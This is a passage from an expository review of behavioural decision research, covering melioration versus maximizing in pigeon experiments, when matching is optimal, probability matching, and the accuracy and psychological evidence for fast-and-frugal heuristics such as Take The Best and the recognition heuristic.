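where *f* is zero when the rates are equal and increases with the difference between them. The animal needs only two running averages and a comparison. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that the theory does not specify how far back these averages reach, which leaves some room in its predictions.

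To see which choices melioration produces in Prelec's example, suppose a person chooses B at random on a share *q* of trials. Each choice of B then yields a reward with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98*q*), while each choice of A still yields one with probability 0.03.

| Share of choices given to B | Rewards per 100 choices of B | Rewards per 100 choices of A | Rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
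| 10% | 16.9 | 3.0 | 4.39 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.74 |
| 66% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.59 |

A person who starts by choosing B 10 percent of the time earns very close to the most that random choice can achieve. But B's local rate is more than five times A's, so melioration leads the person to choose B more often, and income falls until the two rates are equal, with B chosen 66 percent of the time. The person mistakenly judges an extra choice of B by the average return from B, when most of the reward from that choice is reward they would have collected later anyway.

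### Tests on pigeons

Herrnstein's original experiment cannot show whether pigeons maximize, because when both keys use interval schedules, the division of pecks that yields the most rewards is close to matching. Prelec calculates how many rewards a pigeon would get if one key made a reward available every 3 minutes on average and the other every 6 minutes. At 100 pecks a minute, the best division yields 29.56 rewards an hour. A bird that divided its pecks equally would get 29.51, and one that preferred the poorer key by two to one would still get about 99 percent of the maximum.

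The hourly total varies by about five rewards by chance, so a bird would need hundreds of hours to find the best division between the keys by comparing totals. Many animals start to match within a session or two. They could easily learn this quickly by comparing the keys, because one delivers about 20 rewards an hour and the other about 10. Prelec's calculation is therefore good evidence that their near-optimal behavior does not come from tracking the total.

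Pairing an interval schedule with a ratio schedule is a better test. To maximize food, a bird should peck mostly at the ratio key and visit the interval key now and then to collect any food that has become available. In 1979, Herrnstein and Gene Heyman found that pigeons instead roughly matched, with some bias toward the ratio key, and gave up an average of 60 rewards an hour, or 30 percent of their total rate.

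Prelec used the same data to test an odd consequence of matching. If the ratio key rewards one peck in 30, a matching bird must also average one reward per 30 pecks on the interval key. Its total rewards then equal its total pecks divided by 30, however many rewards the interval schedule offers. Two of the four birds made substantial use of the ratio key. When the interval schedule offered 90, 120 and 240 rewards an hour, their total rewards averaged 269, 249 and 271, so they gained almost nothing from the extra food. The other two birds rarely used the ratio key, and their totals did increase.

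The matching may be weaker evidence than it seems. *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* reports a computer simulation of responses to this kind of pairing, in which matching appeared regardless of the programmed preference. The schedules alone may therefore produce the relation between choices and rewards. But this would not explain why real birds preferred a division that earned them less food.

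One possible explanation is that the pigeons value leisure. A ratio key gives rewards only for pecking, while a bird can rest as the next reward on an interval key becomes available. Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, tested this by replacing the passage of time with pecks. Pecks in one component advanced only that component's ratio schedule, while pecks in the other advanced both schedules. This removed most of the advantage of resting, and the pigeons showed the bias that maximizing predicts toward the component whose pecks advanced both schedules.

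That result is hard to reconcile with melioration. Suppose both schedules require an average of 30 pecks per reward, and a bird makes 270 of every 300 pecks in the second component. It gets about 9 rewards there and up to 10 from its 30 pecks in the first, so the average peck in the first yields up to ten times as much. Melioration would move the bird toward the first component, even though it would get only about 10 rewards if it made all 300 pecks there.

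Prelec had already objected to an earlier version of the leisure argument. A bird that values leisure has a reason to peck less overall, but it should still divide the pecks it does make to get the most food. Prelec also describes a schedule that Vaughan designed to deliver 60 rewards an hour as long as a bird pecked at least 60 times. Six birds pecked an average of 65 times a minute, which does not suggest that they valued leisure highly.

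Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, tested melioration more directly by making each key's rate of reward depend on how the bird had recently divided its time. Moving toward the locally richer key gave the bird more food overall in one condition and less in the other. All three pigeons followed the local rates, even when this reduced the total food they received. Bland and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, switching between conditions several times, and most of their pigeons followed the local rates each time.

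In Vaughan's procedure, a bird's choices during one four-minute period set the rates for the next. A later version with six-second periods gave results that seemed to contradict melioration, though defenders of the theory disputed this. The length of the period matters because a bird may notice the consequences of its choices when they follow within seconds, but not when they come minutes later.

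Melioration also does not describe well how preferences develop. In *Choice in Transition* (1988), pigeons moved to a pair of ratio schedules, and their preference for one key did not grow along the curve melioration predicts. A "kinetic" model based on rates of switching between the keys did better. Melioration may therefore be better at predicting where behavior settles than how it gets there. Tests that pair familiar keys in new combinations are another way to study the mechanism.

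Some researchers think the dispute is partly about the currency, meaning the quantity that animals maximize. *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) argues that the two descriptions are compatible, and that birds may maximize if delayed food counts for less than immediate food. In Prelec's example, though, a person who cared only about the next trial would alternate instead of matching. Prelec also argues that assuming such discounting means abandoning the idea that an animal has stable preferences about how to divide its time over a whole session. That idea was central to the maximizing theories he was criticizing.

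### When matching is optimal

We can see what melioration leaves out by writing the average reward as *R* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂, where *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁. A small increase in *p*₁ changes *R* at the rate

d*R*/d*p*₁ = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) + (*p*₁ · d*v*₁/d*p*₁ + *p*₂ · d*v*₂/d*p*₁).

The first part of the sum is the difference between the local rates, and the second is the effect of the animal's choices on those rates. The maximum requires the whole sum to be zero, but melioration stops as soon as the first part is zero.

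Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved that this is true of more than melioration. Any procedure that searches for the maximum but ignores the effect of past choices on present returns will end in matching. They illustrate the cost with a task in which the reward depends on the current choice and the one before it:

| Current choice | Reward if the last choice was 1 | Reward if the last choice was 2 |
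|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Someone who chooses at random and picks option 1 three-quarters of the time is matching, because both options give the same average reward of 0.25. Picking option 1 only a quarter of the time would raise the average to 0.45. Strict alternation would raise it to 0.6, because the rewards would alternate between 1 and 0.2.

A decision-maker that remembers its last choice can treat "after option 1" and "after option 2" as different situations and learn how much reward each option gives in each situation, so its past choices no longer distort the comparison. Sakai and Fukai show that a matching strategy with the right memory can reach the overall maximum, unless it gets stuck at a poorer solution. Melioration's weakness therefore comes from both its limited memory and the comparison it makes.

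Matching can also be optimal without any memory. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, model an animal that visits each option at random times but at a fixed average rate. Suppose it visits an option *p* times a minute, and the option takes an average of *T* minutes to refill after the animal empties it. For each successful visit, the animal makes an average of *pT* visits while the option is still empty. The share of visits that pay is therefore

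*P* = 1/(1 + *pT*),

and the animal collects *pP* = *p*/(1 + *pT*) rewards a minute. A small increase in *p* raises this income at the rate

1/(1 + *pT*)² = *P*².

To maximize total income, the animal should make this marginal gain equal for all options. Since the gain depends only on *P*, this also makes *P* equal, which is matching. The result holds even if some options refill much faster than others.

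The same calculation explains why matching fails when one option is a ratio schedule. The chance of reward on that option does not depend on the rate of visits, so the marginal gain is *P* instead of *P*². In Prelec's example, the best random policy sets B's *P*² equal to A's *P* of 0.03, so choices of B should be rewarded about 17 percent of the time. Matching lowers that figure to 3 percent.

Guo and Hermundstad also consider two other ways in which options can refill. In the first, refill times do not depend on the animal, as with a pail left out in the rain. In the second, every visit restarts the refill, whether or not the animal finds food, as can happen with a beehive when each disturbance scares off the bees. Matching is still optimal if all the options refill in the same one of these ways and their refill times follow the same kind of distribution. It is usually not optimal when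 the options refill in different ways, with exceptions such as when refills occur completely at random.

An invented example shows how much a forager can lose by matching. Suppose it can make an average of one visit a minute, either to a shelf that someone restocks 10 minutes after the forager empties it or to a hive that yields an item only if nobody has disturbed it for 10 minutes. The best policy is to visit the hive about once every 10 minutes and the shelf the rest of the time, for a total of 7.6 items an hour. Under the best matching policy, the forager visits the hive about twice as often and gets only 6.8 items an hour.

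Guo and Hermundstad find that such differences are small where options refill quickly and can be large where they refill slowly. Their model leaves out animals that remember when they last visited an option. In Prelec's example, the regular cycle yields 4.55 rewards per 100 trials and the best random policy yields about 4.4, so memory would slightly increase the animal's rewards.

Deviating from matching can also help when reward rates change. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019), in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, studied two monkeys that chose between colored targets on interval schedules. Reward rates changed without warning about every 100 trials. The monkeys undermatched, and collected a larger share of the available rewards in sessions where they undermatched more.

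Iigaya and colleagues explain this by supposing that a monkey combines a short-term average of rewards with a very long-term one. The short-term average follows changes quickly but is noisy. The long-term average is steadier, but it pulls choices toward an even split because both colors yielded about equal rewards over many sessions. A mixture of the two can estimate current rewards better than either alone. The correlation between undermatching and success fits this explanation, though it does not prove that one caused the other.

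### Probability matching

Probability matching is a different phenomenon with a confusingly similar name. Suppose a light appears on the left in 75 percent of trials and on the right in the rest, in random order, and a person earns money for each correct guess. The best policy is always to guess left, which is right 75 percent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 75 percent of trials. They are then right on only

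0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of trials.

Probability matching violates the matching law. Someone who guesses left 75 percent of the time gets 90 percent of their rewards from the left, so the law would require 90 percent of guesses to be left. But that would raise the left's share of rewards to about 96 percent, which would require still more left guesses, and so on until every guess was left. Some papers nevertheless call probability matching "Herrnstein's law".

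Confusion between the matching law and probability matching makes it harder to tell how common probability matching is in other species. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, report that rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish tend to choose the better option every time. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, list ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates among the animals that match probabilities. But Lo and colleagues treat the two kinds of matching as the same thing, so some of their examples may be of the matching law instead.

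### Searching for patterns

One explanation is that people look for a pattern in the sequence, as many say they do when asked. A person who expects a pattern has to sometimes guess the rarer side, because a correct pattern would include it.

Feher da Silva and Baldo tested whether evolution could produce this behavior. They simulated creatures with small neural networks that had to predict a repeating string of digits, two-thirds of which were ones. After 1,000 generations, creatures that had evolved with short strings predicted them almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits, these creatures still guessed "one" about two-thirds of the time and were right on about 56 percent of trials. Creatures that had evolved with strings too long to learn guessed "one" almost every time and were right on about 67 percent of trials.

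The simulation also shows why searching for patterns could improve accuracy overall. Finding a pattern raises accuracy from 67 to 100 percent, while probability matching in a random sequence lowers it from 67 to 56 percent. If searching always finds a pattern when there is one, it raises average accuracy as long as more than a quarter of sequences have patterns. However, each simulated creature could learn only one string. People can learn many patterns and could in principle stop searching when they find none, so the simulation does not explain why they continue.

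Feher da Silva and Baldo mention too little practice and too little motivation as other possible explanations. If either is correct, people should come closer to maximizing with longer training or higher stakes.

### Selection under shared risk

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, propose that natural selection can favor probability matching itself. Their argument depends on shared risk, as in Robson's example of the two lotteries. In their model, animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In the 75 percent of generations that are sunny, each animal in the valley has three offspring and each on the plateau has none. In rainy generations the reverse is true. Each animal inherits a probability *f* of choosing the valley.

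A type's numbers multiply by 3*f* in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − *f*) in a rainy one. Its typical growth factor over many generations is therefore

3 · *f*^0.75 · (1 − *f*)^0.25,

which is greatest when *f* is 0.75. Animals that always choose the valley have the most offspring on average, but the first rainy generation wipes them all out.

In Brennan and Lo's simulation, ten animals that always chose the valley grew to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then died out in the next. The probability matchers also started with ten and numbered about 174 million after 25 generations. If each animal's weather were independent of the others', selection would instead favor always choosing the valley.

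Exact probability matching is optimal only for certain payoffs. If the more common weather occurs 70 percent of the time and an animal that chooses the wrong site leaves no offspring, selection favors choosing the site suited to that weather 70 percent of the time. If the wrong choice still leaves half as many offspring as the right one, selection favors choosing that site every time.

Lo and colleagues tested this difference on 82 volunteers, who guessed which of two film stars would appear on a screen over 200 trials. One star appeared 70 percent of the time. A correct guess always earned two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned nothing for some people and one dollar for others. Always guessing the more common star was the best policy in both groups, but people mixed their guesses more when a wrong guess earned nothing.

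This is some evidence against low motivation as the main explanation. When wrong guesses earned nothing, guessing the more common star earned an average of 80 cents more per trial than guessing the other. When wrong guesses earned a dollar, the difference was only 40 cents. The first group therefore had more to gain from maximizing, but maximized less. The experiment provides less evidence about training, because 200 trials may not be enough. The paper shows the guesses of one volunteer who settled on the common star after the first few trials and another who kept mixing guesses until the end.

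The payoff result fits Brennan and Lo's prediction, but the volunteers played for money in separate games, so they shared no risk. The model can explain their guesses only if people apply a tendency that evolved under shared risk to situations without it. The search for patterns could also explain the result, since people may look harder for a pattern when each mistake costs them more. People who reported finding a pattern mixed their guesses more, as did those who had taken classes in probability and statistics, perhaps because they were trying to beat the game.

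An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting people watch a device draw each outcome at random. If people mix their guesses because they are looking for a pattern, they should mix them much less once they are convinced there is none. An inherited tendency to randomize should persist and still depend on the payoffs.

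## Fast-and-frugal heuristics and why they can be accurate

People often have to judge something they cannot observe from facts they know. For example, someone may have to say which of two cities has more inhabitants, knowing only that one has a university and the other is a state capital. Gigerenzer's research group calls its rules for such judgments "fast and frugal" because they require little time and information. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced the best known of these rules, Take The Best.

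The rule relies on yes-or-no cues, which it ranks by validity. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which it tells the options apart. If we compare every large German city that has a top-league soccer team with every one that does not, the city with the team is the larger in 87 percent of pairs, so this cue has a validity of 0.87. Take The Best has three parts:

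- Search rule: check the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
- Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
- Decision rule: choose the option that this cue favors.

If no cue distinguishes the options, the person guesses. The table applies the rule to two invented cities, using cue validities that Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
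|---|---|---|---|
| Has hosted a major exposition | 0.91 | no | no |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the intercity rail line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

The exposition cue does not separate the cities, but the soccer cue favors A, so a person using Take The Best chooses A without looking at the other three cues. A person who uses tallying counts the cues in favor of each city and chooses B by three to one. Weighted addition, which weights each cue by its validity, also gives B, with a score of 0.78 + 0.77 + 0.71 = 2.26 against 0.87 for A.

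The better answer depends on how much the cues overlap. If they were independent, B would have about an 81 percent chance of being the larger city. But state capitals tend to have universities and good rail connections, so B's three cues may provide little more evidence than one would.

### When one cue outweighs all the rest

In some environments, Take The Best and weighted addition cannot disagree. Suppose that three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. For each cue, let *d* be 1 if it favors A, −1 if it favors B and 0 if it favors neither. Weighted addition chooses A if

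4*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + *d*₃

is positive and B if it is negative. If the first cue favors A, it contributes 4, and the other two can take away at most 3, so the total is positive. If the first cue favors neither city, the second contributes 2 or −2, which the third cannot cancel. The first cue that separates the cities therefore always decides the sign of the total, just as it decides the choice under Take The Best.

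The same argument works for any number of cues if each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones and the weights follow the same order as the validities. Researchers call such weights non-compensatory, because less important cues together cannot outweigh a more important one. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 do not meet the condition. If the first cue favors A and the others favor B, the total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so weighted addition chooses B.

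Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that many of the real environments their group studied come close to this pattern, because most cues add little to what the best ones already provide. That helps explain how a person can ignore most cues and lose almost no accuracy, but not how Take The Best could ever be more accurate than a weighted sum, since two methods that always agree are equally accurate.

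### The prediction contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's first contest used nine cues and the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 3,403 pairs. They simulated people who recognized anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew different shares of the facts about them. On average across these simulated people, Take The Best was right in 65.8 percent of pairs, tallying in 65.6 percent, and multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit known cases, in 65.7 percent. Simulated people using Take The Best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, compared with 20 for the other methods.

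The regression weights in that contest came from the actual populations of the same cities, so the contest did not test prediction. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a stricter contest on 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two houses sold for more or which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. They fitted each method to part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. One of the methods, Minimalist, is a version of Take The Best that checks the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results.

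| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit its weights, but its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on new cases. Take The Best lost only 4 points and predicted the new cases more accurately than regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that when they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected Take The Best to predict 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

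Regression may be a weak benchmark for Take The Best. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, point out that regression assumes the effects of the cues add up, which is appropriate only in some environments. They tested four other methods in the city contest: a small neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and two methods that judge a new pair by its similarity to remembered pairs. Take The Best did better than these methods when there were few pairs to learn from and slightly worse when there were many. Most of the methods scored about the same, so they concluded that the contest gives no strong reason to prefer Take The Best as a model of how people think.

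Henry Brighton reanalyzed this contest in 2006 and found that the test had included the pairs the methods learned from, which favored methods that fit those pairs closely. When he tested the methods only on new pairs, Take The Best beat every rival at every sample size, and a similar pattern appeared in most of the 20 datasets.

But some complex methods can beat Take The Best. Chater and colleagues cite simulations by Persson and Juslin in which two methods did better with small samples. One relies on remembered examples, and the other is ridge regression, which works like ordinary regression but pulls all the weights toward zero.

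### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics. Imagine that a learner draws many samples of the same size from one environment and learns a separate rule from each. Bias is the difference between the average of these rules and the truth. Variance measures how much the rules differ from one sample to another. The average error on new cases is then

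total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A flexible method can match almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low. But it also matches accidental patterns in each sample, so its variance is high. A simple method may be unable to match the true pattern, but its predictions change less from sample to sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a fourth-degree polynomial, best predicted the temperatures on the other days. They then generated artificial temperatures from a known third-degree curve plus random noise. A second-degree curve predicted new temperatures better than a tenth-degree curve, even though a second-degree curve cannot match the shape of a third-degree one.

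To learn Take The Best from a sample, a person needs only the direction of each cue and the order of the cues. A small error in estimating a cue's validity makes no difference unless it changes that order. Regression estimates a precise weight for every cue and adjusts it for the cue's overlap with all the others, so any chance variation in the sample affects the result. This variation matters less as the sample grows, and the advantage can shift to regression, the more flexible method.

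To test this explanation, Gigerenzer and Brighton changed only the search rule of Take The Best. Their version recalculates each cue's validity from the cases that earlier cues leave undecided, which accounts for the overlap between cues. It fits known cases better than the original, but it was less accurate on new German cities, where it did about as well as the neural network and the other complex methods.

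In this comparison, the original rule did better in an artificial environment where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible, but worse in one where the cues were uncorrelated and had non-compensatory weights, even though it has no bias there. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both environments. So the structure that lets Take The Best match a weighted sum does not guarantee that it will predict well from a small sample.

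Ignoring weights can also work well in finance. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study in which DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 optimizing methods with the rule of dividing money equally among the available funds, using seven investment problems. The optimizing methods estimated the best division from ten years of past data, but none consistently earned more than the equal split.

### The cost of ordering the cues

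Critics object that Take The Best looks simple only because someone has already ranked the cues. To calculate the validities of nine cues from all 3,403 pairs of German cities, a person would have to make 30,627 comparisons and know which city in each pair is larger. The average of 2.4 cues per decision in the 20 datasets does not include this work.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer accept that learning the order of cues without help requires counting cases and getting feedback. They argue that this is still much easier than finding regression weights, because calculating validities does not involve the correlations between cues. People could instead learn the order from others, and natural selection could provide it in animals. Simulations show that accuracy stays high even when the order only roughly matches validity.

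Cues ranked from a small sample will often be in the wrong order. The soccer cue separates about 30 percent of city pairs, so only about six pairs in a sample of 20 can be used to estimate its validity. That estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while the soccer cue is only 9 points more valid than the rail cue. But Take The Best's scores on new cases in the 20 datasets already include the effect of such mistakes, because it learned its cue order from the training cases. Even Minimalist, which tries cues in random order, scored only 6 points lower on average.

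A person who knows little about the order of the cues can change the stopping rule and continue until two cues favor the same option. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this works well when cues are easy to look up, and that its accuracy depends little on knowing their order. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) propose a computational model of how people discover different heuristics in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*.

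Chater and colleagues also question whether looking up fewer cues saves time. It does if people retrieve facts from memory one by one. But a network of neurons could add up many weighted cues in a single step, while checking them in sequence might take longer. People combine many sources of information very quickly when they understand speech or plan a movement. Memory for facts about cities may be slower, but researchers would need experiments to find out, since they can't tell from the number of cues alone.

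### Heuristics as extreme priors

The best method may still use information that simple rules ignore, even when those rules predict better than regression. Parpart, Jones and Love examined the methods between simple rules and regression in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, its expectations before seeing any data, and revises those expectations as data come in. The stronger the prior, the less the data change them.

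Parpart, Jones and Love proved that tallying and Take The Best both result from infinitely strong priors. For tallying, the learner knows which direction each cue points and expects every weight to be close to zero. As this expectation gets stronger, the weights shrink but also become more nearly equal. Only their relative sizes affect the choice, so in the limit the learner counts cues.

Take The Best requires a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap. When this prior is infinitely strong, the weight of each cue depends only on its own validity, and a learner who follows the single strongest cue makes the same choices as someone using Take The Best. If the prior has no strength, the result is ordinary regression.

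An invented example shows why the best strength usually lies between the extremes. Suppose that the true weight of a cue is 0.2 above the average weight. Tallying treats the difference as zero, which gives a squared error of 0.04. If a learner instead estimates the difference from a small sample, with a standard error of 0.3, the squared error averages 0.09. Tallying is therefore better than trusting the estimate. But if the learner multiplies the estimate by 0.3, the average squared error is only

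(0.7 × 0.2)² + (0.3 × 0.3)² = 0.028.

With four times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.15. Using the estimate unchanged then gives an error of 0.0225, which is better than tallying, but multiplying the estimate by 0.64 reduces the error to 0.0144.

Parpart and colleagues found this pattern in the same 20 datasets. When the methods learned from 10 or 20 pairs, Take The Best predicted better than ordinary regression in 18 datasets and tallying did so in 11. More training data can reverse the result. For house prices, Take The Best predicted better than regression after 20 training pairs but worse after 100. In the model that leads to tallying, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 datasets, whether there were 10, 20 or 115 training pairs. The model that leads to Take The Best also usually predicted best with a prior of intermediate strength.

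The simulations also showed one reason for tallying's earlier success. When the researchers gave both methods the direction of every cue, regression predicted better than tallying, even with only 10 training pairs. Much of regression's inaccuracy with small samples therefore seems to come from weighting some cues in the wrong direction.

One limit of these results is that Parpart and colleagues compared many strengths on the test cases, whereas a real learner has to choose one beforehand. In the invented example with the small sample, a learner who multiplied the estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.3 would have an error of 0.059, which is worse than tallying. A defender of heuristics can therefore argue that a crude rule is safer for someone who does not know how far to trust the data. However, Parpart and colleagues found that the best strength for a given dataset was roughly the same for all three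 sample sizes, so it would be easier to learn from experience. Another limit is that all of the datasets reduced measurements such as floor area to yes-or-no cues by splitting them at the median, which discards information that a more complex method might have used.

Using less information can improve predictions when the alternative is a method that relies too heavily on a small sample, as ordinary regression does. But the comparison with intermediate priors shows that a learner who can choose any method does better to keep the information and give it less weight. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that where less is more, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort. Heuristics still take less effort, and the contests show that people who use them often lose very little accuracy.

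### The recognition heuristic

The recognition heuristic, which is to bet on the option one recognizes, is even simpler than Take The Best, but it works only for people who have not heard of some of the options. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked small groups of Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans and all the Germans correctly chose San Diego.

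The heuristic can explain only some of the Germans' answers, because about half of them had heard of both cities. The result was less dramatic in a larger comparison, in which 50 Turkish students and 54 British students predicted the winners of English soccer matches. The Turkish students were right 63 percent of the time and the British students 66 percent. The Turkish students knew very little about the teams, but when only one of the two teams was familiar to them, they chose it in 95 percent of cases.

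Recognition is informative because newspapers and conversations mention large cities more often than small ones. Recognition can also guide animals. Norway rats prefer foods they have smelled on the breath of other rats, which helps them avoid poison. They prefer these foods even if the other rat was sick, so they seem to ignore further information that could matter.

To see how knowing less can lead to better answers, suppose that there are *N* cities and a person recognizes *n* of them. Let α be the recognition validity, the share of correct answers when the person recognizes exactly one city in a pair and chooses it. Let β be the knowledge validity, the share of correct answers when the person recognizes both and has to rely on other facts. A person who recognizes neither city guesses and is right half the time. If we count the pairs of each kind, the share of correct answers over all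 pairs is

[2*n*(*N* − *n*)α + ½(*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)β] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

The table gives results for 100 cities and a recognition validity of 0.8, about what Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured for German cities in a pilot study of 26 Chicago students.

| Cities recognized | Correct if β = 0.6 | Correct if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 60.1% | 60.8% |
| 60 | 68.1% | 75.3% |
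| 80 | 66.1% | 78.8% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 80.0% |

With a knowledge validity of 0.6, a person who recognizes 60 cities is right more often than one who recognizes all 100. This is the less-is-more effect, and it occurs whenever α is greater than β. Consider a person who recognizes every city but one. That city appears in a share 2/*N* of all pairs, and the person gets a proportion α of them right by choosing the other city. Once the person has heard of the last city too, the proportion falls to β, so overall accuracy falls by

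(2/*N*)(α − β).

With 100 cities and the values in the first column of results, the loss from this last step is 0.4 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same as people recognize more cities. In practice, someone who has heard of more cities has probably also learned more facts about them, which raises β and can remove the less-is-more effect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations of German cities produced the effect at every level of knowledge about the cues, but the simulations used a recognition validity fixed in advance at about 0.8.

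In the same contest, two linear methods did worse because they gave recognition too little influence. They counted known negative facts, such as the lack of a university, against a city. As a result, they often chose a city the person had never heard of over one with many known negatives, and they were right in only about 62 percent of pairs. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these methods follow the recognition heuristic first, they became as accurate as the others.

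The less-is-more effect also does not mean that discarding information improves judgment. Learning a new city's name adds some evidence but also removes some, because a person who has heard of every city can no longer use recognition to tell them apart. Someone who remembered which names were new, or noticed how often each one came up, could keep the evidence from recognition and still use the new facts.

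## Whether people use fast-and-frugal heuristics

A heuristic can predict city sizes or house prices well even if nobody uses it. To find out whether people use it, researchers have to identify the process behind a decision, which is rarely clear from the decision itself.

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tried to predict the bail decisions of magistrates in two London courts with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The three questions in one version are whether the prosecution, an earlier court or the police had already taken a position against the defendant. The first yes predicts a punitive decision, such as custody, and three noes predict unconditional bail. The tree predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck," because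 the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the facts of the case.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer say that such trees are typically 88 percent accurate on new cases. But a rule that considers all the cues also predicted the decisions well, and the magistrates themselves said that they weighed the many factors listed in the Bail Act, such as the severity of the crime and whether the defendant had a home. They may have used the tree unconsciously, but Hutchinson and Gigerenzer acknowledge that outcomes alone are not convincing evidence of this.

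Inconsistent decisions make it even harder to tell the models apart. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* describes a study in which Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates hypothetical cases. Seven appeared twice with only the name changed, and more than two-thirds of the magistrates contradicted themselves at least once. If a contradiction was equally likely on every repeated case, the chance was about 15 percent each time. For a yes-or-no decision, no fixed rule could then match more than about 92 percent of the answers. If real bail decisions are similarly erratic, several rules could come close to that limit.

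Dhami's comparison also favored the tree because, as Bröder pointed out, the tree could use whatever number of cues fitted best, while the rival model had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, let the number of cues vary in both kinds of model when they analyzed 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges. A rule like Dhami's used fewer than two cues on average and a weighted sum used six to nine, but they predicted whether a punishment would be harsh or mild about equally well. The simple rule was right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, so the result is weak evidence that the judges used either procedure.

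### Ways to observe the process

Many laboratory tests of Take The Best use a stock-market game that Arndt Bröder introduced in 2000. A player picks the more profitable of two fictional companies, using yes-or-no cues such as whether each company has financial reserves. In most versions, the player pays a small sum to reveal each cue.

To classify players by their choices, researchers calculate what each strategy would choose in every pair, allow for random errors, and pick the strategy that makes the player's choices most likely. Walsh, Collins and Gluck (2015), in *Verbal Reports Reveal Strategies in Multiple-Cue Probabilistic Inference*, did this for 19 people who each made 120 choices. Take The Best was the best fit for 12 of them. Tallying or weighted addition was the best fit for another 6. These are compensatory strategies, meaning that weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger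 one. Both types of strategy fitted the remaining person equally well.

On average, people's choices matched their best-fitting strategy 87 percent of the time. But Take The Best and weighted addition disagreed on only 20 of the 120 pairs, so someone who always used weighted addition would match Take The Best 83 percent of the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that someone used a particular strategy, and the classification depends mostly on the few pairs where the strategies disagree.

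Information boards provide more evidence. They hide each cue until the person clicks on it, and record which cues people open, in what order, and when they stop. In Walsh and colleagues' experiment, people whose choices fitted Take The Best opened the most valid cue first in 92 percent of trials and stopped right after the first cue that separated the companies in 85 percent, compared with 41 and 51 percent for the others. However, people may open a cue and then ignore it, and having to click may discourage them from looking. Eye tracking solves only the second problem, and people can also use a remembered fact without looking at anything.

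Walsh and colleagues also asked people to think aloud. As expected, those whose choices fitted Take The Best compared the companies on a single cue more often than the others did. But two of them had looked at only some of the cues and counted the yeses for each company, which happened to give the same answers as Take The Best. When the researchers combined the evidence from choices, search and speech, they put 10 people in the Take The Best group and 9 in the compensatory group.

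Speech is imperfect evidence too. In 21 of the roughly 90 trials where both the choice and the speech pointed to a particular strategy, they pointed to different ones. Analyzing speech also takes a lot of work, since this small experiment produced 12,602 relevant remarks. *Verbal reports as data revisited* (Ostrovsky and Newell, 2024) proposes using language models to classify people's descriptions of their strategies.

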